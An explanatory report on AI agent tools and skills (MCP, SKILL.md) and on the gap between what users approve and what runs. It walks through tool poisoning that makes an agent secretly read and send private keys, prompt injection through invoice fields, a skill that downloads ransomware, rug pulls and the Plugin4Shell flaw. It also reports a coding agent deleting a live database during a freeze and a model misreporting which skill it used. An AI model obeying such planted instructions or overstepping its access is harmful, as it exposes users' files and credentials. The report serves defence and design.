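# Usability and security in tool and skill interfaces for AI agents

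## What are tools and skills, and what happens when an agent uses one?

An AI agent is a language model with software attached that lets it take actions as well as write text. For example, an agent asked to total a folder of invoices can produce a spreadsheet, whereas a chatbot would explain how to do it. Agents get these abilities from tools and skills. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a file or sends an email, that the model can call by name with arguments. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. People who use agents mostly see a short label for each tool or skill, not the code behind it, which may be long. This makes agents easy to use, but it also lets harmful or excessive actions go unnoticed.

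The host application is the program that runs the agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It loads the tools and skills, passes text to the model, acts on the model's requests and shows the user what happens. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the host (or a program the host talks to) runs ordinary code to open the file.

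The current arrangement is recent, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through three designs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plugins in 2023. All their code stayed on the plugin provider's servers, and each plugin had to pass a review before publication. Writing one took programming expertise, few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which followed in November 2024, is an open standard that lets a separate program, an MCP server, offer tools to any host that supports the protocol. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of code. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), published the format as an open standard that December. Anyone who can write instructions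 can write a skill, and several dozen products now load them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that each design gave authors more freedom but gave up some constraint.

### One tool call, step by step

MCP names its versions by date. The current one, 2026-07-28, was announced on that day (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's page on tools uses a weather service as its example, which is simple enough to follow from end to end (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

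The host first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name (here `get_weather`), a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the arguments the tool accepts. `get_weather` needs one argument, a city name or zip code. An entry may also include a display title and icons to show the user, but it has no field for the tool's code.

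Next, the host combines the entries from all its servers and places them in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also holds the conversation and the host's own instructions. The model uses a tool's description to judge when the tool is useful, so an attacker who can write a description can plant instructions there, a technique called tool poisoning.

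The user now asks about the weather in New York. The model outputs the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The user doesn't have to mention the tool. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", which means the model can find and invoke them based on the request and the context.

The host intercepts that output before anything runs. It may then show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action. It may instead apply a standing rule, which is a decision the user made earlier about a whole class of actions, or use an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place. According to the specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, and clients (the parts of the host that talk to servers) should also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation; a requirement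 would use "MUST". The same page also lets developers of the host choose the form of user interaction, so a host that never shows a prompt can still follow the protocol.

If the call goes ahead, the host sends the name and arguments to the server, which runs its code. The server may be a process on the user's own machine or a service elsewhere on the internet. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. A weather server would receive "New York" but not the user's reason for asking. The current version of the protocol also lets a server stop midway and return a question for the user, for example to get a missing detail or a confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. The question comes from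 the server's developer, who may know better than the host's developer which operations are dangerous, but whom the user may have reason to distrust.

The result comes back as a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds it to the context, and the model either writes an answer or makes another tool call.

The last step allows prompt injection, in which the model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which an attacker types the overriding instruction into the conversation, from an indirect form, in which the attacker hides it in a web page, an email or a tool's output. The indirect form is hard to eliminate because trusted instructions and untrusted data share one context and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending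 the query and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as part of a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no equivalent separation.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may delete files while tidying a project, or read a folder that the task did not involve. Overreach means taking an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

### One skill, from its name to its script

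Agent Skills' unversioned *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

The following example is an invented skill called `invoice-sheet`, which turns a folder of invoices into a spreadsheet. Later sections also use this example.

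```
invoice-sheet/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/build_sheet.py
```

```
---
name: invoice-sheet
description: Lists a folder of invoices in one spreadsheet,
  with totals in euros. For expenses and bookkeeping.
---
Run scripts/build_sheet.py on the folder the user names.
Tell the user how many invoices it read and which it skipped.
```

The script `build_sheet.py` carries out nearly all of the task. It reads the invoices in one folder, fetches the day's exchange rates from one website, and writes one file, `invoices.xlsx`. Neither the description nor the instructions mention the website.

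Hosts load a skill in stages, an approach called progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). At this stage, the model has only the header of `invoice-sheet`, while the instructions and the script are still on the disk.

Then the user writes, "Put my March invoices in a spreadsheet." The model decides whether a skill fits the request by interpreting the skill's description, which the skill's author wrote and no registry checks for accuracy. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that users can also invoke a skill directly in Claude Code by typing a slash and its name. Either way, all of SKILL.md enters the context. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines.

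The instructions call for the script, so the model emits a command, `python scripts/build_sheet.py March`. The host may show a permission prompt. The computer then runs the script, and whatever the script prints goes back to the model. Anthropic's documentation describes this as efficient because the script's code never loads into the context and only its output takes up space there. An agent with file access could read the script first, but it can also run the script without reading it.

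Loading a skill is a series of tool calls. In the architecture that Li and colleagues describe, the agent fetches SKILL.md with the same general-purpose command tool that later runs the skill's script. When a permission prompt appears partway through a skill, the user is usually deciding whether to let that tool run one command. If the command runs a script, approving it approves every line of the script. Skill authors can list tools for advance approval in an optional header field, `allowed-tools`, but the specification marks this field as experimental.

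The same mechanism allows prompt injection in this example. If the script prints the names of the suppliers it found, a supplier can place an instruction in the model's context by writing it in the name field of an invoice. This can happen even if the skill's author did nothing wrong.

### Whose authority the code runs with

On a personal computer, the script normally runs as the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that agents execute a skill's code "with the agent's permissions", and an agent started on a laptop ordinarily has the permissions of the person who started it. `build_sheet.py` needs only one folder of invoices, but the operating system would also let it open the user's photographs, passwords saved in readable files, and the keys that log in to other machines. Liu and colleagues put skills and MCP servers in the same class as code-editor plugins,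 which also run with full access. Browser extensions, by contrast, run within limits set by the browser.

What a skill can access depends on the host that runs it as well as on the skill's format. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in isolation on the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, and with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added modes that restrict file and network access, but users have to turn them on. A claim that a skill is safe or unsafe is therefore incomplete until it names the host and its settings.

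A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's machine and cannot open files on the user's laptop by itself. What it can access or do depends on the arguments the host sends and on any credentials the user has granted. For example, a weather service can do little with a city name, but a mail service can send mail in the user's name if the user has given it permission.

The usual standard here is least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs. Pan and colleagues take it from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who included it in their 1975 principles for protecting information in computers. Under least privilege, `invoice-sheet` could only read one folder, run one script, contact one website and write one file. One way to enforce these limits is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach. A sandbox with exactly those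 four permissions would stop the script from opening the photographs even if it contained code to do so. The script could still cause harm by writing false totals into the one file it is allowed to write.

### Three views of the same job

The table follows `invoice-sheet` through one run on a host that shows a permission prompt before each command. Other hosts show more or less.

| Moment | What the user sees | What the model receives | What the computer executes |
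|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | The skill's name, if the user opens the list | Name and description | The host's code for reading the header |
| The model selects the skill | A notice that `invoice-sheet` is in use | All of SKILL.md | A command that reads the file |
| The script runs | The command, with a button to approve it | Nothing until the script finishes | Every line of `build_sheet.py`: reading the invoices, contacting the website, writing the file |
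| The result returns | A short summary and the spreadsheet | The script's printed output | The host's code for passing on text |

Neither the user nor the model has the information in the last cell of the third row. Either could find it by opening the script, but much of the convenience of skills comes from not having to. Each detail that an interface hides saves somebody effort but also removes a chance to notice something wrong.

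Suppose the author of `invoice-sheet` releases a new version in which the script, after fetching the exchange rates, also sends a copy of every invoice to a second website. The name, description, command and printed summary stay the same, and the spreadsheet is still correct. Nothing in the two middle columns changes. A user at the prompt can still catch some errors, such as a command that names the April folder when the request was for March, but can't see that the invoices go to a second website, because that website appears only in the script.

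A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification requires that users understand and consent to all data access and operations. Meeting this requirement for `invoice-sheet` by display alone would mean showing the user the whole script before each run and relying on them to read Python. Someone who installed the skill to avoid an hour of typing would then have to review the script every month.

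## What do people gain when the code is hidden?

Hiding the script spares the user of `invoice-sheet` that monthly review. It also gives the model less text to process, which makes each request cheaper and can improve accuracy. Authors can publish a skill without learning to build software.

### Room in the model's context

Everything in the context takes time and money to process, and the context has a maximum size. Progressive disclosure keeps most of each skill out of the context. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* gives a figure of about 100 tokens for each skill's summary (its name and description), so an agent with 100 skills starts with about 10,000 tokens of summaries. When the model uses one skill, its instructions add at most 5,000 more. Loading all 100 instruction files at the start could take 500,000 tokens.

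This comparison exaggerates the saving because 5,000 tokens is a ceiling and most skills are shorter. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 published skills and found that the median instruction file was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens. The table shows the calculation for both sizes.

| Tokens in context with 100 skills | Instructions of 5,000 tokens each | Instructions of 1,200 tokens each |
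|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Summaries and one skill in use | 15,000 | 11,200 |
| Every instruction file | 500,000 | 120,000 |

With one skill in use, the saving is 97% at the ceiling and 91% at the median. The figure for summaries seems realistic. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* puts it at 50 to 100 tokens. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports that the list of 48 built-in skills in OpenHands, an open-source host, ran to 15,449 characters, or about 80 tokens per skill at four characters to a token.

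Tools take up more context because many hosts load every tool's full definition at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes five MCP servers whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. It proposes giving the model only a search tool at the start, which the model uses to load just the definitions it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

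Fewer definitions also make it easier to choose the right tool, especially when two have similar names. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

### Programs that call the tools

Tool results also take up space in the context. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context when the model fetches it, and the model must then rewrite the whole text as an argument to the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens.

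Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) proposes that the model write a short program instead. The program fetches the transcript and passes it to Salesforce, and the model sees only what the program prints. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called the approach sensible but noted that Anthropic had released no code for it.

Anthropic's post gives a worked example in which loading only the tool definitions a task needs cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, but it describes no test behind these figures. Later that month, Anthropic reported that letting programs call tools reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The 37% figure is a better guide to what users can expect, although Anthropic was assessing its own feature.

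Anthropic illustrates the method with a question about which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budgets. With ordinary calls, about 2,000 expense lines enter the context and the model has to add them up. When a program processes the lines instead, the model receives only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

The intermediate steps are then hidden from the model as well as the user. If someone entered a hotel bill twice, a model reading the expense lines might notice, but a program that only adds them up would not. Hiding the steps also has benefits, because private data can pass from one tool to another without reaching the model, and an instruction planted in an expense line cannot influence the model unless the program prints it. In Anthropic's version, the host still receives each tool call as a separate request, labelled as coming from the program,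 so it can log or block calls even when the model never sees their results. However, the host needs a secure place to run the model's code, which adds work that direct tool calls avoid.

The script in `invoice-sheet` saves context in the same way, except that the skill's author wrote the program in advance.

### Less work for authors and users

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) rates the expertise needed to publish a capability as high for ChatGPT Plugins, medium for MCP and low for skills. An MCP author has to build a server, but a bookkeeper could create a skill by writing down how her firm handles late invoices and giving the file to an agent.

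Many people have taken this up. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and just over two million in a snapshot later that year, although the larger figure counts a skill once for each source that lists it. Many skills have few users. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 114,000 complete records from two sites for *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, and 43% had fewer than 100 downloads.

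*From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing trade-off in which plain language is easy for people to write and read but difficult for software to analyse and check.

Users can make one request instead of giving a series of commands. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet of March invoices doesn't have to open each invoice, look up exchange rates or know what Python is. Agent Skills also advises hosts to let the model read a skill's files without asking the user, because otherwise each file would trigger a permission prompt.

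The whole job doesn't necessarily take less work. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents? (2026)* tested skills built from developers' earlier sessions with agents. Agents with these skills took more turns, made more tool calls and had more follow-ups than agents without them. They also checked their work more, and the share of runs reporting successful validation rose from 43.1% to 58.9%. Generic skills had similar effects, so the personal details may have mattered little.

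### Do skills improve results?

The main benchmarks compare agents with and without skills, not visible code with hidden code. There is no reason to expect an agent's score to depend on whether its user has read the script. The results still matter because a user who refuses to run unread code, and has no time to read it, gives up whatever the skill would have added.

SkillsBench has the most favourable results. It contains 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task has suitable skills and an automatic test of the outcome. Across 18 combinations of model and host, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points) and mathematics the least (9.7). The pass rate for office tasks, the group closest to `invoice-sheet`, rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

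Comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skill. Li, Liu and colleagues traced this partly to errors stated confidently in the skills and partly to agents that never found the skills or spent their effort writing them.

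The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because the team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Zhang and Long also found three tasks whose grading rules appeared only in the skill. In one, the agent had to write Excel formulas, but the grader read only the formulas' stored results, and the instruction to recalculate before saving was only in the skill. Two workbooks had identical formulas in all 143 formula cells, but one passed all six tests and the other passed three, solely because the second had no stored results. Recalculating is good advice anyway, so some of the gain on this task is real. The three tasks accounted for about 18% of the total gain in the runs that Zhang and Long analysed, and removing them lowered the average gain from 18.7 points to 16.1.

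Skills taken from public sites do much worse. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software-engineering skills on real code projects in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They generated ten tasks from each skill's text, which should have favoured the skill. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, agents passed an average of 76.6% of checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. The study classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. At its 5% significance threshold, 98 useless skills would produce about five apparent effects by chance, so finding six is little evidence of real effects.

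The `viper-configuration` skill raised scores by 17.7 points, with gains in all four combinations of model and host. It led agents to use the expected software library, which they never added in half of the runs without the skill. At the other extreme, `asyncio-patterns` lowered scores by 17.0 points. Han and colleagues found that agents sometimes followed a skill's templates over the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place. Both cases fit a finding by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Agent Skill Evolution (2026)*, that skills mostly hold an agent to a procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely supply missing knowledge (4.5%).

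*Signal or Noise? (2026)* tested 31 public web-development skills with four models on 1,000 tasks. The skills lowered the average rate of success within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2% and raised token costs by 72% to 394%. The experiment placed the whole instruction file in the prompt, so it didn't test progressive disclosure. But for some models, an irrelevant skill of the same length caused most of the same drop in success, which shows why keeping text out of the context can help.

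The same skill can also help one agent and hinder another. Cheng and colleagues ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models on three hosts and found such reversals on 36.78% of tasks. Some of these may be noise. Zhang and Long had two batches of runs for 13 tasks that showed an overall loss. On eight of those tasks, one batch showed a gain and the other a loss. They found no task with a statistically significant loss, but with three runs per condition, a test would probably miss any loss smaller than about 24 points.

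Choosing a skill by its apparent relevance is also unreliable. Cheng and colleagues ranked public skills by relevance to each of 23 tasks, and in 23.19% of comparisons a lower-ranked skill did better than the top one. Ranking the same skills by whether they supported the operations the task required raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 points. A short description leaves out most of those operations, so hiding the details can make a useful skill harder to find.

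### What would it cost to show everything?

Below is an estimate of how long a user would need to read every file and command in one session of `invoice-sheet`. The reading speeds and the script's length are assumptions, but the length is based on published skills. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the median size of a skill, including all its files, is 7.2 kilobytes. If `invoice-sheet` is that size, nearly all of it is `build_sheet.py`, which would have about 200 lines.

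| What the user reads | Length | Assumed speed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 40 words | 240 words a minute | 10 seconds |
| `build_sheet.py` | 200 lines | 10 to 20 lines a minute | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Two commands and the printed output | 3 short items | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds |

Reading everything would take about 11 to 21 minutes in total. If the skill saves an hour of typing, that is about a fifth to a third of the time saved. The estimate leaves out the libraries the script uses to read invoices and write spreadsheets, which would be far longer than the script. It also assumes the user can read Python, since someone who can't could spend 20 minutes reading and still miss the second website.

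A user would need to read the script only once if they could be sure it hadn't changed. The model could read it every time, using about 1,700 tokens per read, roughly a sixth of what 100 skill summaries take up at the start of a session.

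## What can differ between what the user is shown and what runs?

Few people will spend 20 minutes reading a script before they use it, so most decide from what the host shows them, such as a tool's name, a command or a one-line description. This information can be incomplete when the user gives approval, and it can become inaccurate later. The host may also keep no record of which skill led to an action.

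### The model reads text that the user doesn't see

The host passes a tool's whole description to the model but often shows the user only the tool's name or a short summary. Tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in the description, depends on the model receiving text that the user doesn't see.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an attack that the agent security company demonstrated that April. Its researchers built an MCP server with a calculator tool and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description included instructions to read two private files, pass their contents to the tool in a spare argument, and hide this from the user. One file held settings that often include passwords for other services, and the other held a key for logging in to other machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both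 files and sent their contents to the server. The calculator's code only added two numbers, so someone who checked the code but not the description would have found nothing wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious server that offered another calculator. The calculator's description falsely claimed that all email had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user would have needed to see the calculator's description when connecting the server. Showing each tool's description when the agent called it wouldn't have helped, because the agent called only the trusted email tool.

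Both experiments used one host in early 2025, and Invariant Labs gave no success rate. They show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed with current models.

Skills have a similar weakness in their headers. Li and colleagues point out that the host loads every skill's name and description at the start, so an instruction placed there can take effect even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who studies the main instructions but skims the header may miss the text that can affect more of the agent's work.

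Invariant Labs recommends showing users the descriptions and marking which parts the model receives. This would have exposed the instructions in both calculators to anyone who looked. The host would also have to reveal or remove invisible characters. Pillar Security, cited by Li and colleagues, hid instructions in files for coding assistants using characters that a model could read but a human reviewer couldn't see.

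Showing users the full tool definitions would still leave them a lot to read. The five servers in Anthropic's example had about 55,000 tokens of definitions, which would take nearly three hours to read at three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute.

### The approval window shortens the arguments

Cursor asked the user to confirm the calculator call, but according to Invariant Labs, the confirmation window showed a simple tool name and hid most of the arguments. Even the expanded view left out the private key. The user saw a request to add two numbers, while the model had written out the full key and the server received it.

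Hosts shorten arguments because a long one can push everything else off the screen. In the earlier example of copying a meeting transcript into a customer's record, one argument could be 50,000 tokens long. A host could instead list every argument by name, give its length, and let the user open the full text. A calculator call with a very long third argument would then look odd even before the user opened it. Hosts should always show short arguments that determine where something goes, such as an email's recipient. In the email experiment, the false recipient appeared only in the arguments.

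Even when the interface shows the full arguments, the user may not recognize stolen information in them. Invariant Labs notes that an attacker can instruct the model to encode the information, so the user would see a string of meaningless characters. The string would be suspicious in a calculator call but might pass unnoticed in a file upload, where such strings are normal.

### Neither the user nor the model has read the script

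As with `invoice-sheet`, an approval window can show the complete command without showing any of the script it runs. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration by researchers at the security company Cato Networks, who used a test skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. While the user saw a GIF converter at work and the model received harmless output, the script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, ransomware that encrypts the user's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

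A host could show the script before its first run or have the model read it and summarise what it does. Either step might have caught this skill, since an image converter has little reason to download and run another program. But the ransomware was not in the script, so reading it would have revealed the download instruction but not what the downloaded program did. The same problem affects the libraries that legitimate scripts rely on.

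### One approval covers more than the user saw

A user normally decides whether to install a skill by reading its description and, at most, looking at its instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) argues that this one approval lets the skill direct the agent to do anything the agent can do. The paper uses the term "consent gap" for this mismatch between what the user reviewed and what the skill can do.

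In their notation, *A* is the set of actions available to the agent, such as opening files, contacting websites and running programs. *D* is the smaller set of actions that the skill's description and header declare. The user agrees to *D* but grants *A*, so the gap is *A* \ *D*, the actions that are available to the agent but not declared.

For `invoice-sheet`, *D* includes reading invoices and writing a spreadsheet. *A* \ *D* includes emailing the user's photographs to a stranger, but also contacting the exchange-rate website, which the skill needs to do but its description doesn't mention. An action in *A* \ *D* may therefore be harmful or merely undocumented, and the approval doesn't distinguish between them.

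This gap arises because the interface asks the user to approve the whole skill once, at installation. That approval carries over to later sessions. It also makes no distinction between actions the user could undo, such as creating a file, and actions they couldn't, such as sending an email. The model receives the skill's instructions with nothing to mark them as less trustworthy than the host's.

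A host can reduce the difference between what the user is shown and what runs by restricting what skills can access or by asking before every command. Asking gives the user more chances to refuse, but people pay less attention to repeated prompts.

A skill can also influence the agent after the skill has finished running or the user has removed it. Many agents read files of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. A skill that can write to these files can change how the agent behaves in sessions that don't involve the skill. Once the user removes the skill, it no longer appears in the list, but the model still receives any text the skill added to these files. Li and colleagues suggest that hosts ask for confirmation before anything modifies them.

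Check Point Research found that settings stored in a project could make Claude Code run commands at startup, before it displayed the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Li and colleagues classify this as a programming error in one host, which a later version fixed. The consent gap, however, comes from the design of skills, and they say fixing it would require a change to the specification.

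### The content changes after approval

An author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, can change a tool or skill after the user has approved it. If the host ties the approval to the name, the approval also applies to the new version. The user sees the same entry in the list, while the model receives new text or the computer runs new code. Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for an MCP server that changes a tool's description in this way.

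Sources disagree about whether skills or MCP servers are more exposed to such changes. In a white paper covered by Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma Security argues that skills are less exposed because they are usually static files that the user has to update by hand. An MCP server set to use the latest version can change every time the agent loads it. Li and colleagues consider the problem worse for skills because nothing notifies the user of a change.

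Whether a skill changes after installation depends largely on how the user installed it. A skill folder copied by hand stays the same until someone edits it. A skill may also arrive in a plugin, a package of add-ons for an agent, and some hosts update plugins automatically. Red Hat (2026) warns that rerunning a Claude Code plugin's installation may install the latest code its author has published, with no check against the earlier version.

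A skill's behaviour can change even when its own files don't. SafeDep, a software security company, demonstrated this in January 2026 with a script that named a library but no version number. The computer fetched the current version of the library each time the script ran, so an attacker could publish a harmful version after the skill had been reviewed.

Instructions on a website can change in the same way. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which researchers at the security company AIR built a skill that told the agent to consult a documentation page the researchers controlled. The skill passed every security scanner they tried, and a community repository reviewed and accepted it. The researchers advertised the skill on Instagram, then changed the page and reported gaining control of more than 26,000 agents.

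#### Fixing the version

The usual remedy is pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version. The host can store a hash of the approved files, a short string of characters that changes if any file changes. It can then recompute the hash before each run, and stop to alert the user if the two don't match. Invariant Labs recommends pinning for MCP servers and their tool descriptions.

Pinning would catch the second website in the altered `invoice-sheet`, because adding it changes the script. It would also interrupt the user for every corrected spelling mistake. As a compromise, Li and colleagues propose asking again only when a change's effect on behaviour exceeds some threshold. The threshold would be hard to set, since one added sentence can redirect a model and a long rewrite may change nothing important. The host could at least ask again whenever an edit adds a website or command, however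 short the edit.

A hash covers only the files that go into it. In AIR's June experiment, the hash of the skill's files would have stayed the same throughout. To guard against the change to the documentation page, the host would have had to store a copy of the page or refuse to let the agent follow instructions from it.

#### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also requires the host to check what it has installed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI had omitted this check. Plugin marketplaces had pinned each plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version from git, the program that stores and retrieves versions of code, but didn't check that git had returned it.

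*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how an agent could install the wrong code for a plugin. Git identifies a version by a 40-character hash, but it also lets people name branches, and a branch name can look exactly like a hash. When the two matched, git used the code on the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result.

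The attack required no action from the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the agents repeated the faulty step for plugins users had already installed.

The attack required a code-hosting site that accepts names resembling hashes, such as Bitbucket. GitHub rejects these names. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this protection in its response, and the researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other sites. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR points out that this would exclude sites the agents officially support and wouldn't fix Gemini CLI.

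AIR sells a competing marketplace and has an interest in publicising the flaw, but the vendors' responses support its account. Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without repairing it. According to Constantin, the fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

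Before that fix, a more detailed display would not have helped, because a user who looked up the installed version would have seen the correct hash even though the code was wrong.

Users also need to know when a marketplace withdraws a skill. After a malicious skill spread in July 2026, the sites hosting it removed it within 12 hours of a report. The copies on users' machines remained, and Li and colleagues note that the skills format has no way to send a withdrawal notice to installed copies.

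### The user can't trace an action to a skill

Suppose a user has 20 skills installed and finds that the agent has deleted a folder. The host's log may record the command, the time and which skills the agent loaded. But the model received the skills' instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls as one body of text, and the log doesn't record which part led to the deletion.

Noma Security's white paper, as Help Net Security reports it, contrasts skills with MCP tools. A company can log the arguments sent to an MCP tool and the response it returns. It can also see when a skill loads, but it can only guess whether a later action came from a particular instruction in the skill.

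SentinelOne, another security company, gives the example of a plugin from an unofficial marketplace. When a developer asks the agent to install a common software library, a skill in the plugin redirects the installation to a source an attacker controls. The library works normally, so the developer has no reason to investigate. If they discover the problem later, they'll remember asking for the library themselves.

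Asking a model which skills it used may not produce an accurate answer. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) describes a logic puzzle that Qwen-14B answered incorrectly without a skill and correctly with it, but the model then listed the skill as unused. In another puzzle, removing a skill from one member of a team of agents changed the team's answer, yet the team's explanation cited general "logical reasoning" and "derivation" and didn't name the skill. These are two selected examples with one fairly small model, so they show only that such explanations can be wrong.

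A better log would narrow down the possible causes. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skills were available, which the agent activated or excluded, and which version of each it used. If only `invoice-sheet` was active in the run that deleted the folder, the user could rule out the main instructions of the other 19 skills. But those skills' names and descriptions would still have been in the context and could have caused the deletion, as could the user's own wording.

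Researchers can test whether a skill made a difference by running the same task with and without it. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares the two sequences of actions, finds where they diverge, and matches those points to text in the skill. An investigator could do this with a copy of the deleted folder, but one pair of runs would be weak evidence because an agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task even when nothing has changed.

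The result may also hold only for the model and host tested. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compared 57 security reviews that used skills with matching reviews that didn't. The main stages of the reviews stayed the same, but the skills' effects on the agents' tool calls and workflow varied between combinations of model and host.

### Honest authors create the same gaps

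None of these gaps requires a malicious author. `invoice-sheet`'s original author forgot to mention the exchange-rate website. Leaving out a library's version number is also an easy mistake, and it exposes users to whatever the library's owner publishes next.

Some people use a language model to write their skills, and the model may invent the name of a package that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues recount cases in which Aikido Security found such names in the commands of published skills, and attackers later registered them. The skills' authors had no harmful intent, and the attackers didn't have to change the skills.

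Excessive access can also cause harm without an attacker. Help Net Security cites a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a period when no one was supposed to change the system. A host that warns only about suspicious authors would miss errors like these. Telling the user that a script contacts an undeclared website is useful whether the author omitted the site deliberately or by mistake.

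### Which gaps would a better display close?

Better displays could remove much of the difference for descriptions and arguments, because the host already has the text but hides it. The other differences need additional checks or records, and some uncertainty would remain in every case.

| What the user is missing | What the host could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | The full text, including invisible characters, when the user connects the server | How the model will respond to it |
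| The arguments | Every argument's name and length, with the full text on request | The meaning of encoded text |
| The script | The code, or a summary of the files and websites it uses | The contents of libraries and downloads |
| The scope of the approval | Everything the skill can access, and any standing instructions it has added | Which access it will use |
| Changes since approval | The differences, after checking the installed files | Changes to web pages the skill consults |
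| The cause of an action | The skills and versions active in that run | Which instruction led to the action |

The remaining uncertainty is greatest for instructions written in ordinary language. Software can check which files a script opens and which websites it contacts, though it may miss some. Li and colleagues argue that no existing tool can reliably do this for a SKILL.md file, because a model interprets the instructions anew for each request.

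Even the short instructions in `invoice-sheet` can have different effects with different models. They tell the agent to run the script "on the folder the user names". If a user writes only "Do my invoices", one model may ask which folder to use, while another may choose the whole Documents folder. A user who read the whole skill beforehand might still not know which would happen.

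## How often are published skills and tools unsafe?

A person installing a skill may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a planted attack, so it helps to know how common each is. Published estimates of the share of unsafe skills range from 0.16% to more than a third. Much of the variation comes from researchers counting different things: what a skill can do, whether it contains a weakness, and whether its author meant harm.

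Every version of `invoice-sheet` can do harm, because it runs a script that reads private files and contacts a website. If the script also names a library without a version number, it has a vulnerability. Only the altered version, which copies each invoice to a second website, is malicious.

### Most skills can do something consequential

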